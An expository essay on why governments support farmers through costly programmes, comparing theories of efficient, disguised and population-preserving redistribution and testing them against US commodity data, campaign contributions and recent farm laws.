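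The sugar programme makes it a little easier to tell the two apart. Baking Business' *A.B.A. disappointed in farm-only bill passage* (2013) reports that USDA bought about 91,000 tonnes of surplus sugar for $43.8 million in July 2013, a few weeks after reform nearly passed the House. After the agreements with Mexico, imports from Mexico fell and sugar prices rose. GAO reported that the cost to the economy rose too. Budget spending on the programme stopped, if the growers' figures are right. If waste drove opposition, reform should have gained votes by 2018, but its share of the House vote fell from 48 percent to 33.

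The grain merchants of 1985 are also a problem for the prediction. Alston and his co-authors gave an example in which a planting limit wastes less than a target price that gives farmers the same gain, yet agribusiness prefers the target price. They did not estimate these effects for the 1985 bill, but their example shows how the best-organised opponents of one farm programme can push Congress towards a more wasteful one.

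## Why farm support takes costly forms

In the earlier wheat example, buyers paid $20 above the world price for a tonne that earned a high-cost grower only $5. If they imported the tonne and paid $5 in tax to fund a cheque to the grower, the grower would be just as well off and they would save $15. Yet governments have mostly helped farmers through price supports, tariffs and planting limits, and even when they send cheques, they often pay by the acre.

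Economists disagree about why farm support takes costly forms. Some think these methods waste less than they seem to. Others think voters would resist an open transfer of money to farmers, or that farmers want aid that keeps people farming.

### Planting limits, subsidies and the cost of taxes

Gardner (1983), in *Efficient Redistribution through Commodity Markets*, judged farm programmes by the deadweight loss they cause per dollar moved between consumers and producers. He compared limits on production, which raise the price by making crops scarcer, with deficiency payments, which top up the market price to a higher target. Limits make farmers grow too little, while deficiency payments make them grow too much, and which method wastes less depends on how strongly buyers and growers respond to price.

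Suppose a crop is worth $1 billion, all of it sold at home, and the government wants to make the crop's growers $100 million better off. The table assumes straight-line supply and demand.

| Elasticities | Planting limit | Deficiency payment |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 0.2, supply 0.5 | Wastes $1.5 million | Wastes $8.3 million |
| Demand 0.5, supply 0.2 | Wastes $11.5 million | Wastes $1.4 million |

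In the first row, buyers hardly cut back when the price rises, so the government can raise it 10 percent by shrinking the crop by only 2 percent. Growers gain about 99 cents under this limit for each dollar that everyone else loses, against 92 cents with the deficiency payment. In the second row, growers hardly expand when the price rises, so the deficiency payment mostly pays for wheat they would have grown anyway. For small transfers, the ratio of the limit's waste to the payment's waste is roughly the square of the ratio of the demand elasticity to the supply elasticity.

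Foreign buyers can easily switch suppliers, so growers who export face more elastic demand, which favours supporting them through payments rather than limits on production. American policy broadly fits this pattern, since Congress ended planting limits on grain in 1996, long after exports had become a large part of the market.

The comparison also depends on the cost of raising taxes. In the second row, the government must spend $141 million to make growers $100 million better off, because the larger crop also lowers the price and buyers gain $40 million. If raising each dollar of tax wastes more than about 7 cents, the planting limit becomes the less wasteful method. *On Efficient Redistribution through Commodity Programs and Neglected Social Costs* (1991) credits Gardner with recognising that losses from taxation can change the ranking of farm programmes. Alston and James, in *The Incidence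 of Agricultural Policy*, also include the cost of raising public money in their analysis.

Cash payments to farmers also create waste because they have to be funded by taxes. If raising each dollar wastes 20 cents, paying growers $100 million in cash wastes $20 million, more than the planting limit does in either row. This is the best defence of supporting farmers through prices, although it doesn't account for poor households spending a larger share of their income on food.

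In *Public policies, pressure groups, and dead weight costs*, Becker (1985) applied his model of competing pressure groups to the choice of redistribution method. The efficient redistribution hypothesis is the claim that political competition selects the least wasteful method.

The hypothesis that governments choose efficient forms of support is easier to defend if lump-sum cash payments are excluded. *Efficient Choice among Domestic and Trade Policies in the Grossman-Helpman Interest-Group Model* describes lobbies that offer contributions to a government that also cares about the average consumer. When a small country's government can use both tariffs and production subsidies, it uses only the subsidies, because a tariff also makes consumers buy less. But the model assumes the government cannot make lump-sum payments. In a related model by Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, it can, and it uses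 only those. Lobbies may still dislike cash, because a government that can hand it out freely can make them compete until they have paid as much in contributions as they stand to gain.

Estimates for real programmes also show more waste than the table does. Rausser (1982), in *Political economic markets*, cited a study by La France and de Gorter of American dairy policy from 1970 to 1980. Consumers lost $43.2 billion and producers gained $33 billion, or about 76 cents for each dollar lost. These figures leave out some of the waste. Farmers whose milk was fit only for cheese and butter had a reason to spend money on upgrading to share in the higher price of drinking milk, and Rausser thought this spending might use up much of the gain.

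Canada limited dairy output with quotas instead. The estimated deadweight loss was 12 percent of the value of output there, compared with 8.7 percent in the United States. Rausser attributed the much lower productivity of Canadian dairying partly to the quotas. The United States may therefore have chosen the better of two poor methods, but this does not show that no better one was available.

### Transfers that voters don't recognise

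An article in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, applied Becker's theory to the 2014 US farm bill. It used the theory to predict that successful policies waste less than the alternatives and that politicians can defend them as serving the public. But a policy can be easy to defend without being efficient, and several economists think farm programmes survive because they are easy to defend.

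In 1983 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that interest groups prefer disguised transfers because the public resists a programme less when it appears to have another purpose. Coate and Morris (1995) turned this argument into a model in *On the Form of Transfers to Special Interests*. In the model, voters don't know exactly what a policy does or whether a politician secretly favours the group that benefits.

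A simplified example shows why it matters that voters know neither politicians' motives nor when a subsidy is worthwhile. Suppose voters think 80 percent of politicians are honest and 20 percent want to please farmers. A soil conservation subsidy is worth its cost in half of all years, but voters can't tell which. Honest politicians approve it only when it is worthwhile, while the others always approve it.

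A politician who approves the subsidy has a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three, of being a farmers' friend. If voters remove anyone they think is more likely than not to be one, this politician stays in office. A politician who mails farmers a cheque is voted out, because no honest politician would do that. The farmers' friend therefore chooses the subsidy even if it wastes money.

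The disguise fails if the subsidy is rarely worth its cost. If it is worthwhile in only one year in ten, the probability that the politician favours farmers rises to 71 percent, and voters vote the politician out. The disguise also serves no purpose if voters already know which politicians favour farmers.

In *Inefficient Redistribution*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) raised two objections to the theory that costly subsidies disguise transfers to farmers. First, only policies that might sometimes be efficient can serve as a disguise, and it is hard to think of a good reason for paying farmers to grow wheat that nobody needs. Second, an honest politician who wanted the subsidy for its own sake could prove he wasn't favouring farmers by taxing away their gain. The theory needs a reason why neither he nor a rival does this.

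Sugar fits the theory better than most crops because its support reaches growers through the price and hardly appears in the published payment lists. But the food companies that buy sugar know exactly what the programme does, and they have still lost most of the political fights over it.

### Keeping enough people in farming

Acemoglu and Robinson offered an explanation that doesn't assume voters are confused. They assumed that a government can't bind its successors and, more controversially, that over some range a larger group has more political influence. Under these assumptions, farmers have reason to care how many of them there will be at the next vote. They therefore have reason to prefer higher prices, which help keep people in farming, to cheques, which don't.

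Suppose 18 people farm, 72 work in industry, and 10 young people are about to choose a job for life. In each of two periods, an industrial worker produces 10 units and a farmer 8.8, so all the young people should go into industry. People value a gain in the second period at 0.9 times the same gain in the first.

A tax on industrial workers funds the transfers to farmers. The tax is 4.5 times the amount by which farmers' share of the population exceeds 10 percent, up to a maximum of 0.9. At first farmers are 20 percent of the 90, so each industrial worker pays 0.45 and each farmer receives 1.80. The young pay no tax until the later period.

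| Later period | All ten go into industry | All ten farm |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers out of 100 people | 18 | 28 |
| Tax on each industrial worker | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Transfer to each farmer | 1.64 | 2.08 |

Extra farmers mean the money is shared among more people, but in this case they raise the tax by proportionally more, so existing farmers would like young people to join them.

A young person who expects everyone else to choose industry would earn 10 + 0.9 × (10 − 0.36), or 18.68, in industry and 8.8 + 0.9 × (8.8 + 1.64), or 18.20, in farming. A subsidy slightly above the difference of 0.48, paid to anyone who farms, is enough to make that person choose farming. As others follow, the later transfer grows and farming becomes more attractive, so all ten enter farming.

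The subsidy for the ten newcomers costs 4.8, or 0.27 for each existing farmer. In return, each existing farmer receives 0.44 more in the later period, worth 0.40 now, for a net gain of 0.13. The country loses 12 in output in each period because ten people are in the wrong job.

Everyone could do better if industrial workers could promise the 18 farmers 2.08 each while the young went into industry. That would cost each worker 0.46 instead of 0.81, leaving more than enough to compensate the young, who also gain from the subsidy. But once the young had chosen industry, farmers would be only 18 percent of the population, and the next government would pay them 1.64 instead of the promised 2.08.

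The example also shows a gap in the model. If each young person expects the other nine to farm, farming pays better than industry even without a subsidy (18.59 against 18.27). Acemoglu and Robinson assumed a productivity gap they considered large enough to stop people from farming just for the transfers, and the example meets that condition. But the condition guarantees this only if farmers are at least half the population, because when there are fewer, each farmer receives more than each industrial worker pays. The subsidy in the example is therefore partly protection against young people's pessimism about whether others will farm.

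In the model, farmers have no use for the subsidy when their influence is secure or already gone. With these numbers, they can win nothing once they fall to 10 percent of the population, and they don't need newcomers if they start above a third. The 10 percent threshold is invented, but with any similar threshold, the theory fits the 1930s and 1940s, when about a fifth of Americans lived on farms, better than it fits today.

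Acemoglu and Robinson found that existing farmers whose skills are of little use elsewhere need a smaller subsidy to stay, so the group is more likely to think it worth paying. Farmers who could easily change jobs need a larger subsidy, which wastes more if the group still pays it.

The evidence from France is suggestive. In the early 1960s, when the government wanted lower prices and fewer small farms, the large farmers who ran the FNSEA resisted. Acemoglu and Robinson quoted an observer from 1969 who thought price supports helped preserve the peasantry and, with it, the votes behind the union's demands. A 1995 law set a target of 15,000 new young farmers a year. Large farmers also had a simpler reason to like high prices, since they sold the most.

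Paying farmers by output is a poor way to keep their numbers up. Suppose $100 million goes to 10,000 farms, of which 9,000 are small and together produce a tenth of the crop. Each small farm would get $10,000 if the money were divided equally, but only about $1,100 from a price subsidy. Acemoglu and Robinson replied that equal payments would tempt people to buy a tiny plot and call themselves farmers, so tying aid to output limits entry to a useful number.

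They also cited the American Farm Bureau's defeat of the Brannan Plan, which they dated to 1958, though Agriculture Secretary Charles Brannan proposed it in 1949. The plan would have let the prices of perishable foods fall and paid farmers the difference, with a limit on how much of each farm's output qualified. A lobby that mainly wanted to preserve the number of farmers should have liked the limit.

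### Compensation for farmers who could block a change

Rausser and Foster (1990), in *Public goods and wealth transfer tradeoffs*, reversed the usual account by having consumers and taxpayers choose the form of aid. Suppose public research produces a better seed. Food gets cheaper, but many farmers lose from the lower price and could together block the seed's release. Taxpayers want to buy off just enough farmers to get the seed released, at the lowest possible cost.

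Suppose 60 large farms grow 150 tonnes each and 40 small farms grow 50 tonnes each. The seed costs each large farm $1,000 in lost profit and each small farm more, and 60 farms must consent to its release. The government can't tell how much each farm would lose, so if it sends equal cheques, each has to be $1,000, or $100,000 in total. A payment of $6.67 a tonne also gives each large farm $1,000, but it costs only about $73,000 because the small farms get less. Taxpayers save money as long as the payment doesn't cause too much extra planting.

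In Rausser and Foster's model, the best subsidy rate depends on the farm that has to be won over. The rate equals the percentage by which that farm's output exceeds the average, divided by the elasticity of supply. If the farm produces 10 percent more than average and the elasticity is 0.5, the subsidy should make up 20 percent of the price that growers receive. If its output is average, the government should pay farmers directly instead of subsidising the price. This could explain why aid favours large farms, but only when there is a change that farmers could block. Much farm support has continued for decades without any obvious bargain of this kind.

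### Decoupled payments and their partial reversal

A decoupled payment doesn't depend on what the farmer grows now. In 1996 Congress replaced deficiency payments for grain and cotton with fixed yearly sums based on each farm's past acreage. In reforms agreed in 1992, the European Union cut its support prices for grain by about a third and compensated farmers with payments per hectare. Under a 2003 reform, it began to pay most of its support regardless of what a farm produced, provided the recipient kept the land in good condition.

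The efficient redistribution hypothesis predicts the shift to decoupled payments, though the shift came some sixty years after American price support began. Trade negotiators may deserve as much credit as domestic taxpayers, since the 1994 world trade agreement exempted decoupled payments from its limits on farm subsidies.

Neither the United States nor Europe kept to the change. When crop prices fell in 1998, Congress approved extra payments, and it did so every year until 2001. The 2002 farm law added payments that rose when prices fell, and the 2014 law abolished the fixed payments. In Europe, a 2013 reform let governments link up to 8 percent of their payments, and in some cases more, to particular crops or animals, and nearly all did.

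American farmers also learned that their planting could affect later payments. The 2002 law let them update the acreage on which payments were based, and the 2025 law added up to 30 million acres to reflect recent planting. If a farmer sees an even chance that the next law will count this year's crop and pay $30 an acre for five years, planting one more acre brings an expected $75 in later payments. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly argued that even lump-sum payments keep people in farming if they expect more such payments.

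The obfuscation theory better explains the end of the fixed payments, which were easy to see and arrived even when crop prices were near record highs. In 2006 The Washington Post reported that the government had paid at least $1.3 billion since 2000 to people who did no farming. Many voters considered this a scandal, but to an economist it was the merit of the payments, because nobody had to farm inefficiently to collect one.

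Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fits Europe better, where the reforms mostly stopped rewarding extra output but still required recipients to farm, or at least to look after farmland. From 2015 to 2022 the European Union also required governments to pay young farmers a supplement, similar to the model's subsidy for newcomers. Since 2023 the supplement has been optional, but governments must still set aside money to bring in new farmers, for example through grants for setting up a farm.

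England went further and, from 2024, let recipients of the old European-style payments stop farming and still collect them. In 2025 the government cut the payments so sharply that nobody could receive more than £7,200, and it plans to end them after 2027. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect payments like these to be short-lived, since they do nothing to maintain the number of farmers. But ministers decided on the phase-out before they dropped the requirement to farm, so dropping it can't have caused the phase-out.

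### Crop insurance

As the fixed payments disappeared, crop insurance became a larger part of American farm support. Private companies sell the policies, and the government pays a little over 60 percent of the premium on average. If a policy costs $50 an acre and pays out an average of $50 a year, a farmer who pays $20 for it gains an average of $30 an acre a year. The farmer can then make $20 an acre by planting land that would otherwise lose $10 an acre, and the country as a whole loses the $10.

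Defenders of crop insurance subsidies say that a drought hits thousands of farms at once, and private insurers struggle to cover such losses without government help. This is a good reason for the government to share the risk, but a weaker reason for it to pay most of the premium.

Crop insurance is a poor test of the theories because it fits nearly all of them. It may correct a market failure. It also looks like an ordinary purchase, the premium subsidy a farm can receive has no limit, and recipients don't appear in the public payment lists. Farmers have to keep planting to benefit. Beginning farmers get larger premium subsidies, and the 2025 law extended these from their first five years to their first ten. The companies that sell the policies, including Farm Bureau affiliates, earn money that they wouldn't earn if the government sent farmers cheques instead.

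### Emergency payments in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 USDA announced $12 billion in "bridge" payments, meant to help farmers until the higher reference prices of the 2025 law took effect. Most of the money went to row-crop growers at a flat rate per acre planted that year, about $44 for corn. The payments promised in October 2026 for high diesel prices are also based on acreage.

A payment announced after planting can't change what farmers planted, so the first one wastes little beyond the cost of the taxes that fund it. But emergency aid has come in most years since 2018, and once farmers expect it, it acts as an ordinary planting subsidy. A grower who thinks there is an even chance of another $44 an acre next year has a reason to plant land that would otherwise lose up to $22 an acre.

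The president announced the bridge payments at the White House, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that politicians disguise farm aid. Coate and Morris's version fits a little better, because it requires only a good excuse, and a trade war or a jump in fuel prices might lead an honest politician to help too. But such excuses become less convincing with repeated use. In the example above, voters think there is a one in three chance that the politician is a farmers' friend after one approval, a one in two chance after two in a row, and a two in three chance after three.

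By 2026, supplemental and disaster aid made up more than 60 percent of forecast payments, and farmers had not lost support in Congress. Either voters weren't keeping track of the payments or, more simply, many of them were willing to help farmers.

Paying by the planted acre rewards people who are still farming, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect, but it pays large farms more than small ones. The diesel payment is hard to explain even as compensation, since it is almost twice the expected rise in the cost of growing an acre of corn.

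## Commodities compared: do fewer, larger producers get more protection?

American farm support varies widely by commodity. In 1987 price supports and direct payments made up 53 percent of dairy farmers' receipts and 41 percent of rice growers', but almost none of soybean and hog farmers'. All these farmers dealt with the same Congress and the same voters, so neither the Constitution nor general public sympathy for farming can explain the differences.

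Olson's theory of organising predicts more support for commodities with few growers, or with a few very large ones. Becker's argument about waste implies that support should go to commodities whose output and sales respond little to price. These are often different commodities, so the two predictions can be tested separately.

### Gardner's study of 17 commodities

The best-known test is by Gardner (1987), in *Causes of U.S. Farm Commodity Programs*. His data covered 17 commodities, including beef cattle, corn, potatoes and wool, between 1910 and 1980. He measured protection as producers' gains from direct government payments and from the higher prices that came from limiting supply.

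Gardner sought to explain why some commodities received more protection than others. He wrote that sugar, cotton and tobacco had enjoyed high protection since 1933, and beef cattle had a little. Protection for milk and peanuts increased later, while hogs and eggs never had significant protection.

Some of his variables were proxies for the cost of organising: the number of producers, the concentration of production, output per producer, and how much the main growing areas shifted over time. When a crop moves to another state, it leaves its local associations and legislators behind. Other variables, chiefly the elasticities of supply and demand, were proxies for waste.

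Both kinds of variable mattered. Commodities with less elastic supply or demand got more protection, other things being equal. Protection also rose when farm incomes fell, and when one commodity's market weakened compared with the others. Most of the variation remained unexplained, as Gardner expected. He compared his results to estimates of how demand for Tabasco sauce varies with price and income, which don't explain why people eat it in the first place.

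The long study period includes more than twenty years with no effective price supports, which allows a comparison of farming with and without them. But farm numbers fell for most of the years after 1933, when the supports began, so anything else that changed over those decades could look like an effect of having fewer farmers. Gardner himself thought the hardship of the Depression was the immediate reason the supports began.

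Two years later Gardner (1989), in *Economic Theory and Farm Politics*, was more doubtful. He called the general theories, including Becker's and Olson's, "quite sketchy empirically" and wrote that nobody yet knew how useful they were for explaining how policies evolved. He found regressions on votes and protection levels suggestive but less illuminating than one might hope. He thought at least one theory could be rejected fairly decisively, the populist belief that a ruling elite runs farm policy against ordinary farmers, because ordinary farmers paid little tax and received large subsidies.

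### Campaign contributions

A newer study, Lopez's *Campaign Contributions and Agricultural Subsidies* (2001), uses donations to congressional candidates from political action committees, the funds through which American interest groups give to campaigns. It covers 36 commodities, with data on 12 crops and animal products for 1982, 1987 and 1992, and on 24 fruits and vegetables for 1987 only.

The table gives his figures for support to nine commodities as a share of producers' receipts, excluding research and subsidised inputs. The farm numbers are rounded from the 1987 farm census, except those for sugar, which come from a comment on Gardner's article. Poultry farms are those selling broiler chickens.

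| Commodity | Farms | Support, 1982 | Support, 1987 | Support, 1992 | Contributions, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 12,000 | 18% | 41% | 49% | $39,000 |
| Sugar | 10,000–15,000 | 58% | 53% | 47% | $1.47 million |
| Poultry | 28,000 | 0% | 19% | 1% | $336,000 |
| Milk | 200,000 | 44% | 53% | 40% | $1.36 million |
| Pork | 240,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | $188,000 |
| Wheat | 350,000 | 5% | 54% | 30% | $63,000 |
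| Soybeans | 440,000 | 1% | 0% | 0% | $144,000 |
| Corn | 630,000 | 1% | 34% | 16% | $143,000 |
| Beef | 842,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% | $567,000 |

Rice and sugar fit Olson's theory well, with few producers and high protection, and so does beef, with many producers and little protection. The commodities in the middle of the table show no clear pattern. Wheat had nearly thirty times as many farms as rice, yet it got a higher rate of support in 1987. Support for wheat had been only 5 percent five years earlier, and the number of wheat growers did not change nearly enough to explain the increase. Market prices had fallen while the prices guaranteed to growers had not.

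Support per farm follows the number of farms more closely. Dividing Lopez's total transfers for 1987, which include the input subsidies, by the number of farms gives about $71,000 for rice, $16,000 for wheat and corn, and $1,800 for soybeans. But a rice farm also grew a far more valuable crop than the average wheat farm, so rice growers received more per farm without getting a higher rate of support.

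Lopez estimated that an extra $100,000 from a commodity group raised its support by 5.4 percentage points, and that the same sum from allied industries, such as fertiliser makers, raised it by 5.2 points. An extra $100,000 from opponents, such as food processors, cut support by 11.8 points, about twice the effect of the growers' own money. He also found that the commodity group gave nearly $5 more for each extra dollar from opponents, a reaction that Becker's model allows for and Ando did not find. This result rests on very few cases, though. Of the 12 crops and animal products, only beef, milk, sugar and poultry faced any opposing contributions in 1987, and these were also the four whose producers gave the most.

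Campaign contributions best explain support for sugar and milk. Lopez's model predicts that without political action committees, support would be 8 percent instead of 70 for sugar and 5 percent instead of 58 for milk. Rice would lose less than 3 percentage points and wheat less than 7. Rice growers' contributions fell by about half between 1982 and 1992, while their support rose from 18 percent of receipts to 49. The model also predicts support of 21 percent for soybeans and 14 percent for pork, though both had almost none.

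Lopez estimates that an extra dollar of contributions brought farmers about $2,100 on average, and corn growers $16,590. Much of the difference between crops comes from his model's assumption that $1,000 in contributions raises support by the same number of percentage points for any commodity. That is hard to believe, since in 1987 one point was worth roughly $220 million to corn growers and $270,000 to raspberry growers.

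### How many farms is too many?

Lopez also estimated that contributions rise with the number of farms up to a turning point of 480, then fall. He read this figure as 480 farms and concluded that smaller sectors are better at raising money.

That reading can't be right. With *N* farms, his equation adds 0.96*N* − 0.001*N*² thousand dollars to a group's contributions. For the 841,780 beef farms, it comes to about minus $700 billion. If *N* counts thousands of farms, it comes to plus $100,000, which is at least possible. The turning point is then 480,000 farms, and among the commodities in the table only corn and beef are past it. For every other commodity, more farms would mean more money, the reverse of what Lopez concluded. (He rounded the coefficients, so the turning point could be anywhere from about 320,000 to 960,000 farms.)

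Even on this reading, the result doesn't refute Olson, because a group's total contributions can rise with its size while each member gives less, as in the contests between groups described earlier. But the result does remove what looked like the most direct evidence that small commodity groups raise more money.

The concentration of donations is a better clue. Gawande (2005), in *The Structure of Lobbying and Protection in U.S. Agriculture*, found that agriculture has many political action committees but that, in most sectors, very few of them make most of the contributions. Olson would expect this if lobbying depends on a handful of large members. Gawande also found that sectors whose committees spent more had more protection from specific tariffs (a fixed charge per unit) and non-tariff barriers.

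In *Lobbying and Agricultural Trade Policy in the United States* (2006), Gawande and Bernard Hoekman used data from the late 1990s to test a model in which politicians weigh contributions against the welfare of voters. The data fit the model's general predictions. Earlier tests, mostly outside farming, had oddly suggested that governments care overwhelmingly about general welfare and hardly at all about contributions. Gawande and Hoekman proposed a way to reconcile the simple model with the complicated way governments make decisions. Lopez had explained the puzzle differently. He thought farm groups pay far less than their subsidies are worth, so the size of their contributions is a poor measure of how much politicians value them.

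### Hogs, chickens and eggs

Having few, large producers is not enough to win support, since the egg, chicken and pork industries have no price supports. A few hundred companies own nearly all the laying hens in America, and a small number of processors own the chickens raised for meat and pay farmers under contract to raise them. The number of farms with hogs fell from about 240,000 in 1987 to 66,000 in 2017, and the pork lobby was strong enough to get a ban on California's pork rules into a House bill.

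Becker's theory explains this better than Olson's. Meat and eggs are like the pencils in Bullock's comparison, because anyone with capital and feed can build another hog barn or henhouse. Gardner made the same argument about sweet potatoes, which need little specialised land. A subsidy would produce a surplus without making growers much richer. Production limits wouldn't work well either, because shoppers would buy something else.

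Large meat companies also have other ways to make money. They gain when crop programmes keep feed cheap, as the 1985 law did. And because they are few, they can try to raise prices without the government's help by colluding, which is usually illegal. In 2021 the chicken processor Pilgrim's Pride pleaded guilty to fixing prices and paid a fine of about $108 million.

Lopez's estimates are only partly consistent with Becker. Where the government limited supply, commodities with less elastic demand got more support. If demand has an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.5, support is about 4.5 points higher, a small effect beside the 40-point gap between rice and pork. Where the government used direct payments, the elasticity of supply made no clear difference. Gardner had assumed that the government picks whichever method wastes less. Lopez got a better fit by using each programme's actual method,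 which suggests that waste alone doesn't decide the choice.

### Dairy and tobacco

Dairy fits Olson's theory poorly for the opposite reason, since it had 200,000 farms and still won one of the highest rates of support. The usual explanation is that cooperatives already collected and sold the milk, so they could also collect money for politics. In 1987 dairy groups gave more political money than any other commodity group except sugar.

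Dairy farmers then became fewer but not better protected. By 2014, when Congress abolished the milk price support, the number of dairy farms had fallen by about three quarters. The programme that replaced it insures farmers against a narrow gap between the price of milk and the cost of feed, and offers its cheapest cover only on a limited amount of milk from each farm. The 2025 budget law raised that amount from 5 million to 6 million pounds a year, roughly what 250 cows produce. A lobby run by big producers for their own benefit would be unlikely to have chosen such a limit.

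Tobacco had more than 100,000 growers in the 1980s, many with only a few acres, yet its protection was among the highest. Smokers barely respond to price, so limiting the crop caused little economic waste at home. Growers were also concentrated in a few southern states, where the programme mattered to every legislator. Some of the support went to people who didn't grow the crop. By 1981 tobacco farmers owned only 24 percent of the quota for the main type and rented much of the rest from others, including retired farmers and heirs.

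### Fruit and vegetables

In Lopez's figures for 1987, output support averaged under 2 percent for the ten fruits and about 16 percent for the fourteen vegetables, though textbooks often treat fruit and vegetables as one unsupported group. The support probably came mostly through tariffs and marketing rules. Peas got 29 percent and tomatoes 21.

The number of growers doesn't explain the differences in support among commodities. Celery had the fewest farms in the sample, 377, and its support was about 8 percent, the same as for potatoes. Whether a crop can be stored probably matters more. The government can take wheat, cotton or sugar as collateral for a loan, but lettuce spoils too quickly for that.

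Fruit and vegetable growers did get a form of protection that isn't counted in any table of support. In 1996 Congress let grain farmers plant nearly anything on their subsidised acres except fruit and vegetables. A corn grower who switched to tomatoes could lose payments. Vegetable growers defended the rule because it kept subsidised competitors out of their markets. The 2014 law relaxed the rule but did not remove it.

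### Who gained from the 2025 reference prices

Rice, peanuts and cotton are the best modern cases for the idea that crops with fewer growers get more protection. The 2025 budget law raised their reference prices. The table's farm counts are rounded from the 2017 census.

| Crop | Farms | Old reference price | New reference price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 4,600 | $14.00 per 100 pounds | $16.90 | 21% |
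| Peanuts | 6,400 | $535 a ton | $630 | 18% |
| Cotton (with seed) | 16,000 | 36.7 cents a pound | 42 cents | 14% |
| Wheat | 100,000 | $5.50 a bushel | $6.35 | 15% |
| Soybeans | 303,000 | $8.40 a bushel | $10.00 | 19% |
| Corn | 305,000 | $3.70 a bushel | $4.10 | 11% |

Rice growers got the largest increase and corn growers the smallest, but soybean growers, with 66 times as many farms as rice, got nearly as large an increase. Cotton growers got a slightly smaller increase than wheat growers. Judged by the size of the increase alone, having fewer growers was not a great advantage.

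Under the old reference prices, however, long-grain rice and peanut growers could collect payments for every crop from 2014 to 2021, because the market price was always below the reference price, often by a fifth or more. Soybeans never sold below their reference price. The 2025 law partly made up for this. After years of high prices, payments can start when the market price is as much as 15 percent above the reference price. For the 2025 soybean crop, they start below about $10.71 a bushel, compared with about $9.66 under the old law. At a market price of $10, a grower gets about 71 cents a bushel on the eligible crop, instead of nothing under the old law.

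Peanut growers also have their own payment limit, so a farmer who grows peanuts and cotton can collect up to the limit on each. Corn growers seem unlikely to get such a provision, because it would cost far more.

The bridge payments of December 2025 followed a similar pattern. Rice growers got about $133 an acre and cotton growers $117, against $44 for corn and $31 for soybeans. USDA based these rates on its estimates of each crop's losses, and an acre of rice costs more to grow than an acre of soybeans. But by my rough estimate, rice and cotton growers also got two or three times as much as corn and soybean growers relative to the value of their crops.

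### Imports and exports

Some economists think trade explains protection better than group size does. The United States can easily protect a commodity it imports, because a tariff or quota raises the price at no cost to the federal budget. This applies to sugar and milk but not to rice, wheat or cotton, since the country exports a large part of each crop.

Lopez found that commodities at a trade disadvantage got somewhat more support, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Gawande found no association between protection and either imports' share of the market or the share of output exported.

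Trade position may also be partly a result of support. Gardner (1989), in *Agricultural Protection in Industrial Countries*, noted that American price supports in the 1950s were high enough that they would have drawn in large imports of grain and dairy products if the government had not restricted them. The government restricted these imports to protect the price supports. A study based only on the low level of imports could easily have missed this.

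### Programmes inherited from the 1930s

The simplest rival explanation is that crops have support now because they had it before. *History of Agricultural Price-Support and Adjustment Programs, 1933-84* (Bowers, Rasmussen and Baker, 1984) traces the programmes of the 1980s back to the Federal Farm Board of 1929 and the farm laws of 1933 and 1938. By 1949 Congress had guaranteed support for six "basic" crops: corn, cotton, peanuts, rice, tobacco and wheat. All six were still among the most heavily supported commodities in the 1980s. Sugar and milk had their own programmes from the same period. Soybeans, a minor crop in the early 1930s, were not among the basic crops.

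That list predicts support in 1987 much better than the number of growers does. Having few growers may help a group defend its programme, but it can't explain how cotton growers got theirs. Around 1930 nearly two million American farms grew cotton, so cotton growers were one of the largest economic groups in the country when they won their programme. They kept it while their numbers fell by more than 99 percent.

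The 1933 law also covered hogs, and that year the government bought and slaughtered about six million young pigs to raise the price. But hog support did not last, which suggests that an early start is not enough to keep protection where output is easy to expand.

Old programmes are hard to remove partly because people have paid for the benefits. When a programme makes land or quota more valuable, the original owner takes the gain. The next buyer pays the higher price and would lose money if the programme ended. Tullock called this the transitional gains trap.

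Tobacco quota shows how buyers judged the risk. In 1984 a pound of quota in North Carolina rented for about 45 cents a year and sold for around four times that, a return of 25 percent. Other investments paid about 10 percent, so Gardner calculated that buyers expected the quota to lose about 15 percent of its value each year. If all of that reflected a fear that Congress would end the programme, buyers gave it only a 4 percent chance of lasting another 20 years. It lasted until 2004, and Congress then paid quota owners to give it up. (Some of the expected loss was probably due to shrinking quotas, so buyers may have been less pessimistic than this.)

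### Whether subsidies create large farms

Support may also make farms larger. A rice grower who collects payments on 2,000 acres can outbid a neighbour for the next 200. Concentration and high support would then occur together even if concentration did nothing for the lobby. USDA's *Commodity Payments, Farm Business Survival, and Farm Size Growth* tested this using farm censuses from 1982 to 2002 and found that higher payments were associated with better farm survival and faster growth.

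Subsidies can't be the main cause of concentration, however, because the number of hog farms fell by 73 percent between 1987 and 2017 with almost no support, while the number of rice farms fell by about 62 percent with a great deal of support.

Support could also reinforce itself if it made growers richer and they spent more on politics to win still more. Gardner considered whether the first group to organise might end up with everything this way, but thought rising waste would prevent it. Lopez's estimates suggest the feedback is weak. A 10-point rise in support leads to about $18,700 more in contributions, which buy one more point of support, and the next round adds a tenth of a point.

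## Countries and periods compared: did fewer farmers mean a stronger lobby?

Comparing American commodity groups can't show how the decline in the national farm population affected their political strength, because they all went through the same decline and lobbied the same Congress. Countries differ much more. Korean farmers received 46 percent less than world prices for their products in 1955 and 160 percent more in 1987, while farming fell from most of the country's jobs to about a fifth. International comparisons suggest that farm support rises as farmers become fewer, but only until they are about one worker in twenty. It is less clear whether support rises because farm lobbies grow stronger or because everyone else minds the cost less.

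### Olson on distance

In *Space, Agriculture, and Organization*, Olson (1985) tried to explain why poor countries tax their many farmers while rich ones subsidise their few, a contrast that Krueger later described. He pointed out that Europe was like the poor countries before it industrialised, when, as Adam Smith complained, the towns rigged trade against the countryside.

Olson argues that farmers remain a large group even in a rich country because farming takes so much land. American farming and forestry used more than 95 percent of the land in economic use but produced less than 5 percent of national income. With one worker per square mile, a supervisor of ten workers has to watch ten square miles of varying soil and weather. Very large farms therefore tend to lose out to family farms, as the "bonanza farms" on nineteenth-century railway land did. That leaves tens or hundreds of thousands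 of producers of each major crop.

A large group can organise only if its members can reach one another. In countries with bad roads, low literacy and unstable governments, scattered farmers rarely organise, but a few manufacturers in the capital can. The manufacturers win tariffs that raise the prices farmers pay for tools and cloth. Once transport, schooling and political stability improve, farmers can organise too, although they still need selective incentives.

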